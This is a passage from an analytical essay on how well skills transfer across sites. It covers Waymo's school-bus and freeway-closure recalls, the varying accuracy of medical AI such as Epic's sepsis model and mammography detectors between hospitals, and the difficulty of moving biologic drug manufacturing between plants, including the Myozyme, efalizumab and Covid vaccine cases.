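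In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and district staff did whatever the Waymo team asked during four hours of tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterward. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

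Waymo may not have needed the pictures of stop arms from many angles that the session could have supplied. Waymo said the original fault affected cars that had already stopped or begun stopping for a bus, so the cars had detected the bus and then responded incorrectly. That kind of mistake depended on how the software predicted other traffic would behave, and parked buses in a quiet lot would reveal little about it.

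At least one later violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but nobody crashed.

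The November update could not have corrected the assistant's mistake, but software that reliably recognised the flashing lights would not have needed the assistant's help. A rule barring assistants from overruling a visible stop arm might also have prevented the violation, but it could leave a car stuck behind a broken-down bus.

### What the November 2026 inquiry adds

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether an earlier software update had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential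 and has not yet found that the update failed.

Austin's figures alone would not give that majority, because at least 14 of the district's 24 violations came before Waymo's November 5 letter. NHTSA must therefore have left out some of Austin's incidents, or included incidents from later months or from other places, such as Atlanta, where schools recorded six.

Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. This fits NHTSA's account, since the incidents after the update could all have happened by then. If so, the cars kept breaking the law for up to four months after Waymo corrected the fault it knew about.

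### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo has had similar trouble with roadworks. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to help the cars respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

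Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated all 3,871 affected cars between June 16 and June 29, and began returning to freeways on June 25. Freeway service in the Bay Area did not resume until about the end of July, according to Barmann (2026), *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

The remedy did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that it acted after three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another was involved in an incident with highway patrol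 vehicles in San Francisco. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed a police officer's directions, then briefly lost sight of the officer and had a collision. Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways until it had one. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

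### The same fault in every car

Each of these filings either lists the defect in 100% of affected cars or covers the whole driverless fleet. Cars running copies of the same software have the same weaknesses, so the 24 violations Austin's cameras caught were, in effect, all by the same driver.

Shared faults also cause failures to arrive in groups. Suppose each of n cars has a probability q of misreading a lane closure. On average, nq of them will misread it, whether or not the cars are alike. But if the errors of any two cars have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

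nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For unrelated drivers, ρ is zero. If each has a 1% chance of misreading the cones, the chance that seven in a row do is one in 100 trillion. For identical cars that see exactly the same scene, ρ is one, and the chance that all seven misread the cones is still 1% because either all of them do or none do. Real cars fall in between because they arrive at different moments and in different traffic. The seven cars in the Bay Area suggest that ρ was well above zero, but estimating it would require knowing how many other Waymos passed the same cones safely.

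This clustering makes a fleet more dangerous in some ways than you would expect from its average record, which in Waymo's case is far better than that of human drivers. A road crew might cope with one car in its work zone but not with seven, and emergency services face the same difficulty.

One advantage of a shared fault is that a single incident can reveal it in every car. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted driving by its whole fleet at times and places with a high risk of such floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. Human drivers have to learn such lessons separately. Hafezizadeh attributed the fall in illegal passes in Austin to fewer repeat offenders, which suggests that many drivers changed their behaviour only after they received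 a citation themselves.

### Days to send, months to confirm

Waymo could restrict its cars within a day because it only had to change where they could drive. Developing software that could handle flooding took much longer. When Waymo filed the flood recall in May, more than two weeks after the incident, it was still working on the final remedy.

| Fault | What Waymo sent | When every car had it | What followed |
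|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | Software update | November 17, 2025 | More violations; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
| Flooded roads | Driving restrictions | April 20, 2026 | Final remedy still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes | June 29, 2026 | More closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| Manual traffic control | Software update | November 6, 2026 | Too recent to judge |
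| Closed freeway lanes | Halt to freeway driving | November 2026 | Remedy unfinished |

A car can receive a software update in minutes, but the two earlier updates took 12 and 13 days to reach every car because Waymo releases new software in stages. The rest of the work took longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known school bus violation and the end of the November rollout, and by Waymo's account citations continued until about March.

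Part of the delay comes from waiting to see whether a remedy has worked. If Waymo's cars had kept passing Austin's buses 1.5 times a week at random, they would still have had a 22% chance of going a week without a violation. It takes two clean weeks to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all. Showing that it has fallen to a tenth of its old level takes 20 clean weeks, by the rule of three (3/0.15).

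Austin had roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and Waymo's reply in early November. At the old rate, the cars would have committed about 30 violations in that time. If the cameras and the district were still catching violations as before, the lack of citations is good evidence of a large improvement. It cannot show whether the improvement came from the software update, better remote assistance or some other change.

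Pooling results from more cities could have provided the evidence sooner, if the fix worked equally well in all of them. Waymo did not need school districts' cameras for this, because it could search its own logs for every stopped bus.

### Local or general?

The school bus failures look mostly like a fleet-wide problem. Waymo traced the first ones to software that all its cars were running, and nothing in its explanation is specific to Austin. The Atlanta incident happened on the same day as the first case in Waymo's filing. Austin's higher count may be largely due to its school district's cameras, since a district without them would miss most violations.

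Some local differences could still matter. States have different rules about when oncoming traffic must stop for a school bus on a divided road, and NHTSA asked Waymo whether its cars treat school buses differently from place to place. But the January 12 violation happened on an undivided street in clear weather and daylight, where the car clearly had to wait.

The case is weak evidence that a good skill fails when copied to a new city, because Waymo's cars lacked part of a skill they needed in every American city, and copying spread that gap. In the formula L + na, most of this work belongs to L, the effort of learning to drive at all, which Waymo must evidently repeat whenever an update damages something that used to work.

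Roadworks are a more mixed case because cones and closure signs look much alike across the country, but their arrangement changes from one night to the next. The June remedy addressed both, with software that better recognised construction zones and operational changes that helped identify planned ones in advance. Waymo can send the location of a planned closure to every car before work begins, but if the crew moves its cones at midnight, the first car to arrive still has to work out the new layout on its own.

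## Does the same medical AI work equally well in every hospital?

Waymo updates its software so often that a new failure may come from the update, the city or both. Medical AI allows a cleaner comparison, because a company can install the same model in hundreds of hospitals and leave it unchanged for years. If the model then does worse in one hospital than in another, the difference must come from the hospitals or from how researchers measured the results.

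The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### X-rays that revealed their hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients there but 0.717 at the NIH. The network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there but 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither did clearly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to reveal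 a modest drop.

A third network, trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai, had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. Within either hospital, it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its higher score on the combined X-rays came mainly from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a rule that ignored the X-rays and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained only to recognise the hospital, correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

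The researchers then built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the network's AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 at those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. In the dishwasher example, a model did better when it could tell which kitchen it was in. Recognizing the location doesn't help in a place the model has never seen, and learning to do so here seems to have displaced some of what the network might have learned about lungs.

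Pooling wasn't necessarily harmful overall. The network trained on all the X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either single-hospital network's. With 39 cases, though, the difference could be luck.

### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, so each hospital had an exact copy.

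Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

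Some of the gap comes from the Michigan researchers' different definition of sepsis, not from the change of hospital. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each from when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and gave the model no credit for warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what to count.

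A later study of nine hospitals in one network better isolates the effect of location. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the study's results for each hospital for their review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. The same model was therefore moderately useful in some hospitals and nearly useless in others.

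### What differs between hospitals

Hospitals differ most obviously in their patients. Specialist centres that take the most complicated cases see more sepsis that begins during the stay, which is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.90 and 0.92 at the two where most cases began in the emergency department, and 0.82 and 0.85 at the two specialist centres, where fewer than half did.

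A hospital's equipment can affect how well a medical AI works, even when the patients are similar. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial breast-cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms from one Swiss canton (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). With the same alarm threshold for all machines, it flagged 23.5% of images from Siemens machines and 5.0% from Philips machines. It missed 2 of the 62 cancers radiologists had found on the Siemens images and 12 of the 33 on the Philips images. The detector's manufacturer said its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

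Hospitals also record different things at different times. Epic's second version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and better weights would not make up for the missing result. Without reliable scores, the 2026 study had to leave out 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at Michigan.

Staff decisions also affect the data. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, and such an order suggests that a doctor already suspects an infection. When researchers gave the model only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A model that depends on such clues will do worse in hospitals where doctors order tests later.

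A sepsis model's warnings can distort the records used to retrain it. If a nurse responds to an alarm and the patient gets antibiotics in time, sepsis may never develop, and the alarm looks false in the data. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns that retraining has to allow for such feedback loops. Two hospitals that start with identical software could end up with quite different training data because their staff respond differently to alarms.

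### The same detector where disease is rarer

The value of an alarm depends on how common the disease is, even if nothing else differs between hospitals. Suppose a detector catches 80% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
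| True alarms | 800 | 80 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms per true alarm | 1.1 | 12.4 |

In general, if the detector catches a share s of the sick and flags a share f of the healthy, and a share p of patients are sick, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

f(1 − p) / (sp).

The detector has the same AUC in both hospitals, but nurses in hospital B might reasonably start ignoring it. In a real example from the pneumonia study, researchers set the NIH network's threshold separately at each hospital so that it caught at least 95% of cases. Its alarms were right 40% of the time at Mount Sinai and 1.2% of the time in Indiana, even though its AUC was slightly higher in Indiana.

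Recalibration adjusts what a model's scores mean, or the threshold for an alarm, without changing how the model ranks patients. If two hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, the correction is simple:

odds in B = odds in A × [p_B/(1 − p_B)] / [p_A/(1 − p_A)].

A score that means a 50% risk in hospital A (odds of 1) means a risk of about 8% in hospital B (odds of 1/11). To make this correction, hospital B needs only its own disease rate. Estimating that rate to within a fifth of its true value takes roughly 90 cases, and finding that many takes about 860 patients in hospital A and 9,500 in hospital B. The corrected risks would be accurate, but hospital B would still get 12.4 false alarms for every true one unless it raised the threshold and missed more cases.

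### Has the gap narrowed?

Recent models lose less performance when they are moved to a new hospital, although many still need local adjustment. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers detected within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and gave slightly more false alarms. Its performance held up at all five services, even though they used different machines and procedures.

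Google's researchers then ran the system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on images from about 2016. It ranked women by cancer risk as well as before, but at the two services that ran the sites it would have called back 11.3% and 12.3% of them for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. This is an example of distribution shift. After about two weeks and 3,678 women, the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second was still more than twice the human rate. People can notice a threshold that is too low within weeks because it recalls too many women, but one that is too high can go unnoticed for years, until the missed cancers appear.

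In the Swiss study, giving each type of machine its own threshold reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers caught from 109 to 111 out of 130. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, so the real gain is probably a little smaller. The detector still missed 8 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images, and recalibration cannot add an ability that the model lacks.

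The second version of Epic's model no longer relies on exact copies, because each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. That is a lot for a small hospital, but Michigan's hospital recorded nearly as many in the four months of the 2026 study.

All four health systems in that study had trained the second version locally. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it did better at every site. But Epic also changed the method and the definition of sepsis, and nobody tested the new model without local training, so local data may not account for all of the improvement. The sites still needed different alarm thresholds after local training. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct.

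General models of hospital records also lose less performance than older methods when moved to another health system. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. They used 122,251 intensive care stays at three health systems, then tested predictions of 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. Moving to another health system reduced the networks' average AUC from 0.810 to 0.785. A conventional method's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.715, so the networks did almost as well at a new health system as the conventional method did where it was trained.

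That comparison calls for caution because experts had already converted all the records to a common format, which removed many differences in how hospitals keep them. The researchers also seem to have fitted the last stage of the new models, a simple classifier, to each hospital's own records, an advantage the older method didn't have when it was used at a new hospital.

Pooling the records of all three health systems raised the AUC only from 0.810 to 0.816. It helped most where local data was scarce. A hospital with a few hundred intensive care stays did better with a model trained elsewhere. After roughly 3,000 stays, a model trained from scratch on local records was about as good, though the exact number varied by hospital and measure. Most large hospitals already have that many past stays on file, so they can do this training without waiting for new patients.

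### A sepsis model that travelled without retraining

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built a model called Sepsis Watch from 14 months of its own records. Valan, Prakash and colleagues, most of them from Duke, tested it on past visits to four emergency departments in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). Without local retraining, the model's AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 across 205,005 visits, about as high as in earlier tests at Duke.

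Valan and colleagues attribute some of the Duke model's success to the diversity of Duke's patients. But Epic's first version was trained on data from three health systems and still performed poorly at other hospitals, so variety in the training data cannot be enough. Other differences between the two models probably mattered more. Duke defined sepsis by vital signs, laboratory results and an order for a blood culture, and the Ohio test used the same definition. The test also covered only the first 36 hours of care for patients who came through an emergency department, conditions under which Epic's second version also did best.

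Google's mammography system had similar advantages. Screening produces standard views of the breast, and later biopsies and follow-up show who had cancer, regardless of how a hospital bills. The models that worked well across hospitals had inputs and outcomes that meant much the same thing at every site.

Even Sepsis Watch would need an alarm threshold set for each department. If each Ohio department set its threshold so that 20% of warnings were right, the model would catch 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department and 27% at one of the standalone departments. That standalone department had the highest AUC of the four, so the model was best there at ranking patients with sepsis above those without it. Sepsis was probably rarer there, which would mean more false alarms for each true one.

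## Why does a drug-making process that works in one plant fail in another?

Duke's sepsis model worked in Ohio without retraining because readings such as blood pressure mean the same thing in every emergency department. Factories that make medicines from living cells rarely have that advantage. A company can send a new plant complete instructions in an afternoon, but staff who follow them exactly may still produce a slightly different drug. Regulators investigate these differences closely and publish much of what they find, which makes drug plants a good place to study how much complete knowledge of one site helps at another.

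### Medicines that cells make

A biologic is a medicine that living cells produce. Engineers give the cells a gene for a useful protein, grow them in a stirred tank called a bioreactor, and purify the protein from the liquid. NIH's *Manufacturing Scale-Up of Drugs and Biologics* explains that chemists can identify every component of an ordinary drug. But a biologic can be a thousand times as large, and even batches from the same plant differ slightly.

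Many of the differences are in the sugar chains that cells attach to the protein, which affect how long the drug stays in the blood and which organs absorb it. The gene determines the protein's amino acids, but the sugars also depend on the cells' temperature, oxygen, acidity and food, which is why people in the industry say that "the process is the product". Some of the enzymes that build the chains need manganese, so traces of it in the nutrients or in poorly purified water can change the sugars.

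A bigger tank changes the cells' surroundings even if nothing else changes, because no stirrer speed reproduces all the conditions in a smaller tank. Suppose engineers move a process from a 160-litre tank to a 2,000-litre tank of the same shape, which is 2.3 times as wide. The stirrer's power per litre is proportional to N³D², where N is its speed and D its diameter, and the mixing time is proportional to 1/N. To keep the power per litre the same, the engineers must slow the stirrer by a factor of about 1.75. Mixing then takes 75% longer, so cells spend more time in pockets with too little oxygen. The tips of the blades also move 32% faster, which can damage cells. If the engineers keep the mixing time the same instead, the power per litre rises more than fivefold.

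### Moving a process, step by step

Technology transfer means moving a manufacturing process from one plant or team to another. The common rules come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Its quality-systems guideline, Q10, treats technology transfer as a stage in a drug's life whose goal is to move "product and process knowledge" to wherever the company will make the drug. *Unraveling the Complexities of Technology Transfer* (Chattaway, 2020) points out that a company is trying to move an ability, which is much harder to specify than a piece of equipment.

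The original plant first sends frozen cells, reference samples, and documents covering the recipe, materials, equipment and test methods. This package leaves out much of the know-how. Sending every development report would overwhelm the new team, and according to Chattaway, some knowledge comes out only when somebody asks the right question.

The next step is gap analysis, in which both teams compare the two plants in detail. In BioProcess International's *Technology Transfer for Outsourced Programs* (2025), Nikki Nogal of the Swiss contract manufacturer Lonza gives the example of a plant that counts cells by hand under a microscope and passes its process to a plant with an automatic counter. The cell count determines when to feed the cells and when to change their temperature. If the automatic counter reads 10% high, the new plant will do both too early, even though it follows the instructions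 exactly. An article by a Lonza team in European Pharmaceutical Review adds acidity and oxygen probes to the list of things to compare.

Chattaway sorts the changes that come with a transfer into three types. Deliberate changes are those the company chooses, such as an extra purification step. Induced changes are those the new site forces, such as using a filter where the old plant used a centrifuge. Hidden changes are small, unplanned differences, such as another type of pump, slower heating or a different way of preparing a salt solution. Teams look for hidden changes by walking through the process in the new building, but they find some only by chance and never find others.

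The new plant then makes trial batches, first in small tanks and finally in engineering runs at full size. After that it makes validation batches, which have to show that it can produce the drug consistently.

Comparability testing checks whether the new plant's drug is close enough to the old plant's. ICH's 2004 guideline Q5E requires the two to be highly similar, though not identical, and the company must know enough about the drug to conclude that any remaining differences will not make it less safe or effective. The company starts with laboratory tests, and if they leave real doubt, it has to test the drug in animals or people.

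Chattaway warns that two plants can both pass the usual quality tests and still make different products. Suppose the rules allow a potency between 80 and 120, and the old plant's batches average 95 while the new plant's average 105, with a typical variation of 2. Every batch passes, but the products clearly differ, and the company has to show that the difference is harmless.

Smaller differences between plants take longer to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations, a company needs about 16/δ² batches from each plant. *Manufacturing a chimpanzee adenovirus‐vectored SARS‐CoV‐2 vaccine to meet global needs* (Joe, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) estimates costs for a plant with one 2,000-litre tank that makes 32 batches a year. Such a plant would need six months to make enough batches to detect a difference of one standard deviation, and about two years for a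 difference of half that size.

Finally, regulators must approve the new site. They treat nearly every transfer of a biologic after the first clinical trials as a major change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review such a change to an approved drug within four months.

The total time depends heavily on how much evidence the drug needs. Nogal describes a project in which Lonza developed a new cell line and process for an antibody and transferred it to production within seven months, by doing much of the work in parallel. Doing the development steps in sequence typically adds four to seven months. An approved drug needs more evidence, including tests of whether it stays stable in storage. The American company Genzyme stored vials of one drug at 25°C for six months. Six months of storage followed by four months of review would take ten months, not counting the time to prepare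 the plant and make the batches.

### One enzyme, two verdicts

That drug was Myozyme, a treatment for Pompe disease. People with this rare disorder lack an enzyme that breaks down stored sugar, so the sugar builds up and damages their muscles. Untreated infants with the severe form usually die before they are a year old. Genzyme made the enzyme in 160-litre tanks, then moved to 2,000-litre tanks to meet demand.

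According to the Japanese regulator's review, PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2007), Genzyme found no significant differences in quality in laboratory tests, but the two versions behaved differently in the blood of animals. Genzyme linked this to sialic acid, a sugar at the ends of the chains. Batches with less of it seemed to pass into the liver more easily, and batches from the larger tanks had slightly less on average. Since every batch tested reduced the stored sugar by a similar amount, PMDA accepted that the difference had no major effect.

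The FDA reached the opposite conclusion about the same change, deciding in April 2008 that the 160-litre and 2,000-litre versions were two different products. By then, the larger-scale version had approval in 41 countries and about 900 patients were taking it, according to Genzyme (2008). Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* reports that the FDA was concerned about sugars that help muscles absorb the enzyme. Lincoln Tsang, a regulatory specialist quoted in the article, said that regulators shared technical guidelines but that each assessment depended on individual judgement.

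The small tanks produced so little of the drug that, in the United States, Genzyme reserved their output for infants and children, according to Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease*. Adults there had to get the larger-scale version through a temporary access programme until Genzyme could show that it worked.

The company already had a trial under way. Over 78 weeks, 60 patients received the larger-scale version and 30 received a placebo. By the end, the treated patients walked 25 metres farther in six minutes than at the start, while the placebo group walked 3 metres less. *Statistical Comments* (Kammerman, 2008), the FDA's review of the trial, puts the difference at 28 metres, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 54, and notes that a test better suited to the trial's design fell just short of statistical significance. A trial against a placebo also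 can't show that two versions of a drug are equally good.

The FDA approved the larger-scale version as Lumizyme in 2010. The FDA's *Labeling* covered only patients aged eight and over with the late-onset form. In August 2014, the agency extended the approval to everyone with the disease after finding that Lumizyme from 4,000-litre tanks was "chemically and biochemically comparable" to Myozyme, according to BioCentury's *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme* (2014).

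Genzyme had been running a trial to compare the two versions in infants, but stopped it after the FDA's decision. It had planned to enrol 24 patients but had treated only four, one of them with the larger-scale version. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015) concludes that the trial showed nothing about whether the versions were comparable. The FDA must therefore have relied on other evidence for its 2014 decision. Six years earlier, it had ruled that the larger tanks made a different drug, although the material it compared in 2014 may have been somewhat different.

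### An antibody that changed hands

The biotechnology company XOMA first made efalizumab, an antibody for the skin disease psoriasis, and its partner Genentech took over production during the final clinical trials. Coghill reports that in October 2001 the FDA asked the companies to show that the two plants' versions were equivalent. The companies expected this to take about six months. This case illustrates why Chattaway advises companies to use the same site for the final trials and the first commercial batches.

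BioWorld reported in April 2002 that Genentech's version of the drug had missed the agreed standard for comparability. Genentech and XOMA had made what they considered minor changes to the process, but in a study of 99 patients, Genentech's version reached slightly higher levels in the blood. XOMA's shares fell 42% in a day. The companies gathered more evidence, including a trial with 556 patients, and applied for approval in December 2002, about a year later than planned.

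European regulators found that the antibody from the two plants had the same protein structure and similar effects on cells in the laboratory, but differed in its sugars, electrical charge and protein chain ends. They judged the two versions not comparable and based their decision mainly on trials of Genentech's version (EMEA, *Scientific Discussion*, 2004). The table uses their figures for patients who received the recommended dose.

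| Trial | Plant | Patients | Psoriasis improved by at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD2058g | XOMA | 162 | 38.9% |
| ACD2059g | XOMA | 180 | 26.1% |
| ACD2059g | Genentech | 52 | 9.6% |
| ACD2390g | Genentech | 369 | 26.6% |

Genentech's version did much better in the larger trial that followed the middle one, and XOMA's results differed by 13 percentage points between two trials. Someone who saw only the middle trial might wrongly conclude that the move had ruined the drug. The choice of patients and chance seem to have mattered at least as much as the choice of plant. The plants did make different molecules, but it took hundreds more patients to show that the new one worked well enough.

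### AstraZeneca's uneven plants

During the Covid pandemic, regulators reviewed evidence as it arrived, and companies built manufacturing capacity before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Because there was less waiting for approval, the physical difficulties of moving a process to another plant are easier to see.

Before 2020, neither Oxford University nor its partners AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute of India had made more than about 20,000 doses of an adenovirus-vectored vaccine. Joe and colleagues began with flasks holding 30 millilitres in January 2020, then made a 200-litre batch in April and the first 1,000-litre batch in September. The billionth dose was ready in July 2021. Production eventually spread to 12 countries, according to *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*.

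Some plants did much worse than others. In early 2021, one in Seneffe, Belgium, reportedly produced only about a third of the expected yield, according to Fierce Pharma's *Amid AstraZeneca supply kerfuffle, Belgian plant blamed for shortfalls 'drastically' boosts capacity*. The European Union faced a 60% cut in that quarter's deliveries, according to Duckett's *What is causing AstraZeneca's vaccine production woes?* The low yield at Seneffe could explain the whole cut only if the plant had been due to supply about 90% of the doses. The plant's owner told reporters it had met every requirement of its contract, according to Guarascio.

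AstraZeneca hasn't published a detailed cause. An engineer told Duckett that an error of 0.1 on the pH scale of acidity can badly disrupt production. Pascal Soriot, the company's chief executive, said Britain had signed its contract earlier and so had "an extra three months to fix all the glitches", according to Research Professional News' *Later EU supply caused by later contract signing and manufacturing issues*. Soriot had an obvious reason to blame the contract date, but if his remark is roughly right, three months is an estimate of *a*, the extra work at each new site. The Belgian plant later raised its output considerably.

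A Maryland plant run by the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions had a different problem, contamination. The company kept some cells free of the vaccine virus as a check, but the virus repeatedly got into them. An FDA memo suggests that it probably entered while staff were weighing or preparing ingredients in rooms where the virus was present. Three rounds of corrections between November 2020 and January 2021 made contamination less frequent, but nobody established a definite cause. Emergent was also making Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and cross-contamination at the plant led to the loss of 75 million doses, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024).

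### More modules instead of bigger tanks

Moderna had little manufacturing experience, so in May 2020 it announced a partnership with Lonza. American regulators authorised its vaccine that December, and the company shipped 807 million doses in 2021.

Two features made this process easier to move. First, the vaccine's active ingredient is messenger RNA, which enzymes copy from a DNA template without living cells. Mixing and purity still matter, but there are no cells to react to changes in their surroundings. Second, the partners increased production by adding modules of equipment instead of building much larger ones. Each new module works under nearly the same conditions as the last, so the stirring problem largely disappears. Pfizer did the same with the small mixers that wrap its RNA in fat, and Intel applies a similar idea to entire chip factories.

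Even so, Moderna delivered some European doses late because Lonza couldn't find enough skilled staff. AstraZeneca's process was harder but yielded more doses than Moderna's, nearly three billion by the end of 2021. AstraZeneca had a much larger network of plants, including the Serum Institute's, so trouble at one did not stop the others.

### What complete knowledge would fix

These delays have three causes: lost know-how, unknown physical differences between plants, and required proof. An AI with all the knowledge from the original plant would reduce the delays from some of these causes much more than others.

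Copying AI skill would help most where know-how has been lost. Novavax, another vaccine maker, laid off 30% of its staff in 2016 and sold its only plant in 2019. When it had to move its Covid vaccine process into factories on several continents, yields were poor and purity varied from plant to plant. King reports that regulators eventually relied on the process established at the Serum Institute. An AI that had learned what the departing staff knew would have retained it. It could also advise every plant at once, which would have eased Lonza's shortage of experts. People or robots would still have to operate the equipment.

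Unknown physical differences would remain, because the original plant's operators may never have had a reason to learn about them. Suppose the yield is y = f(x, z), where x is everything the operators have varied and z is the type of pump, which they have never changed. They can't learn how the yield depends on z from the plant's records, however long those records are. This is a form of causal ambiguity, which means not knowing which features of a successful practice make it succeed. An AI that had learned from transfers between many plants would have seen other pumps and could make a much better guess.

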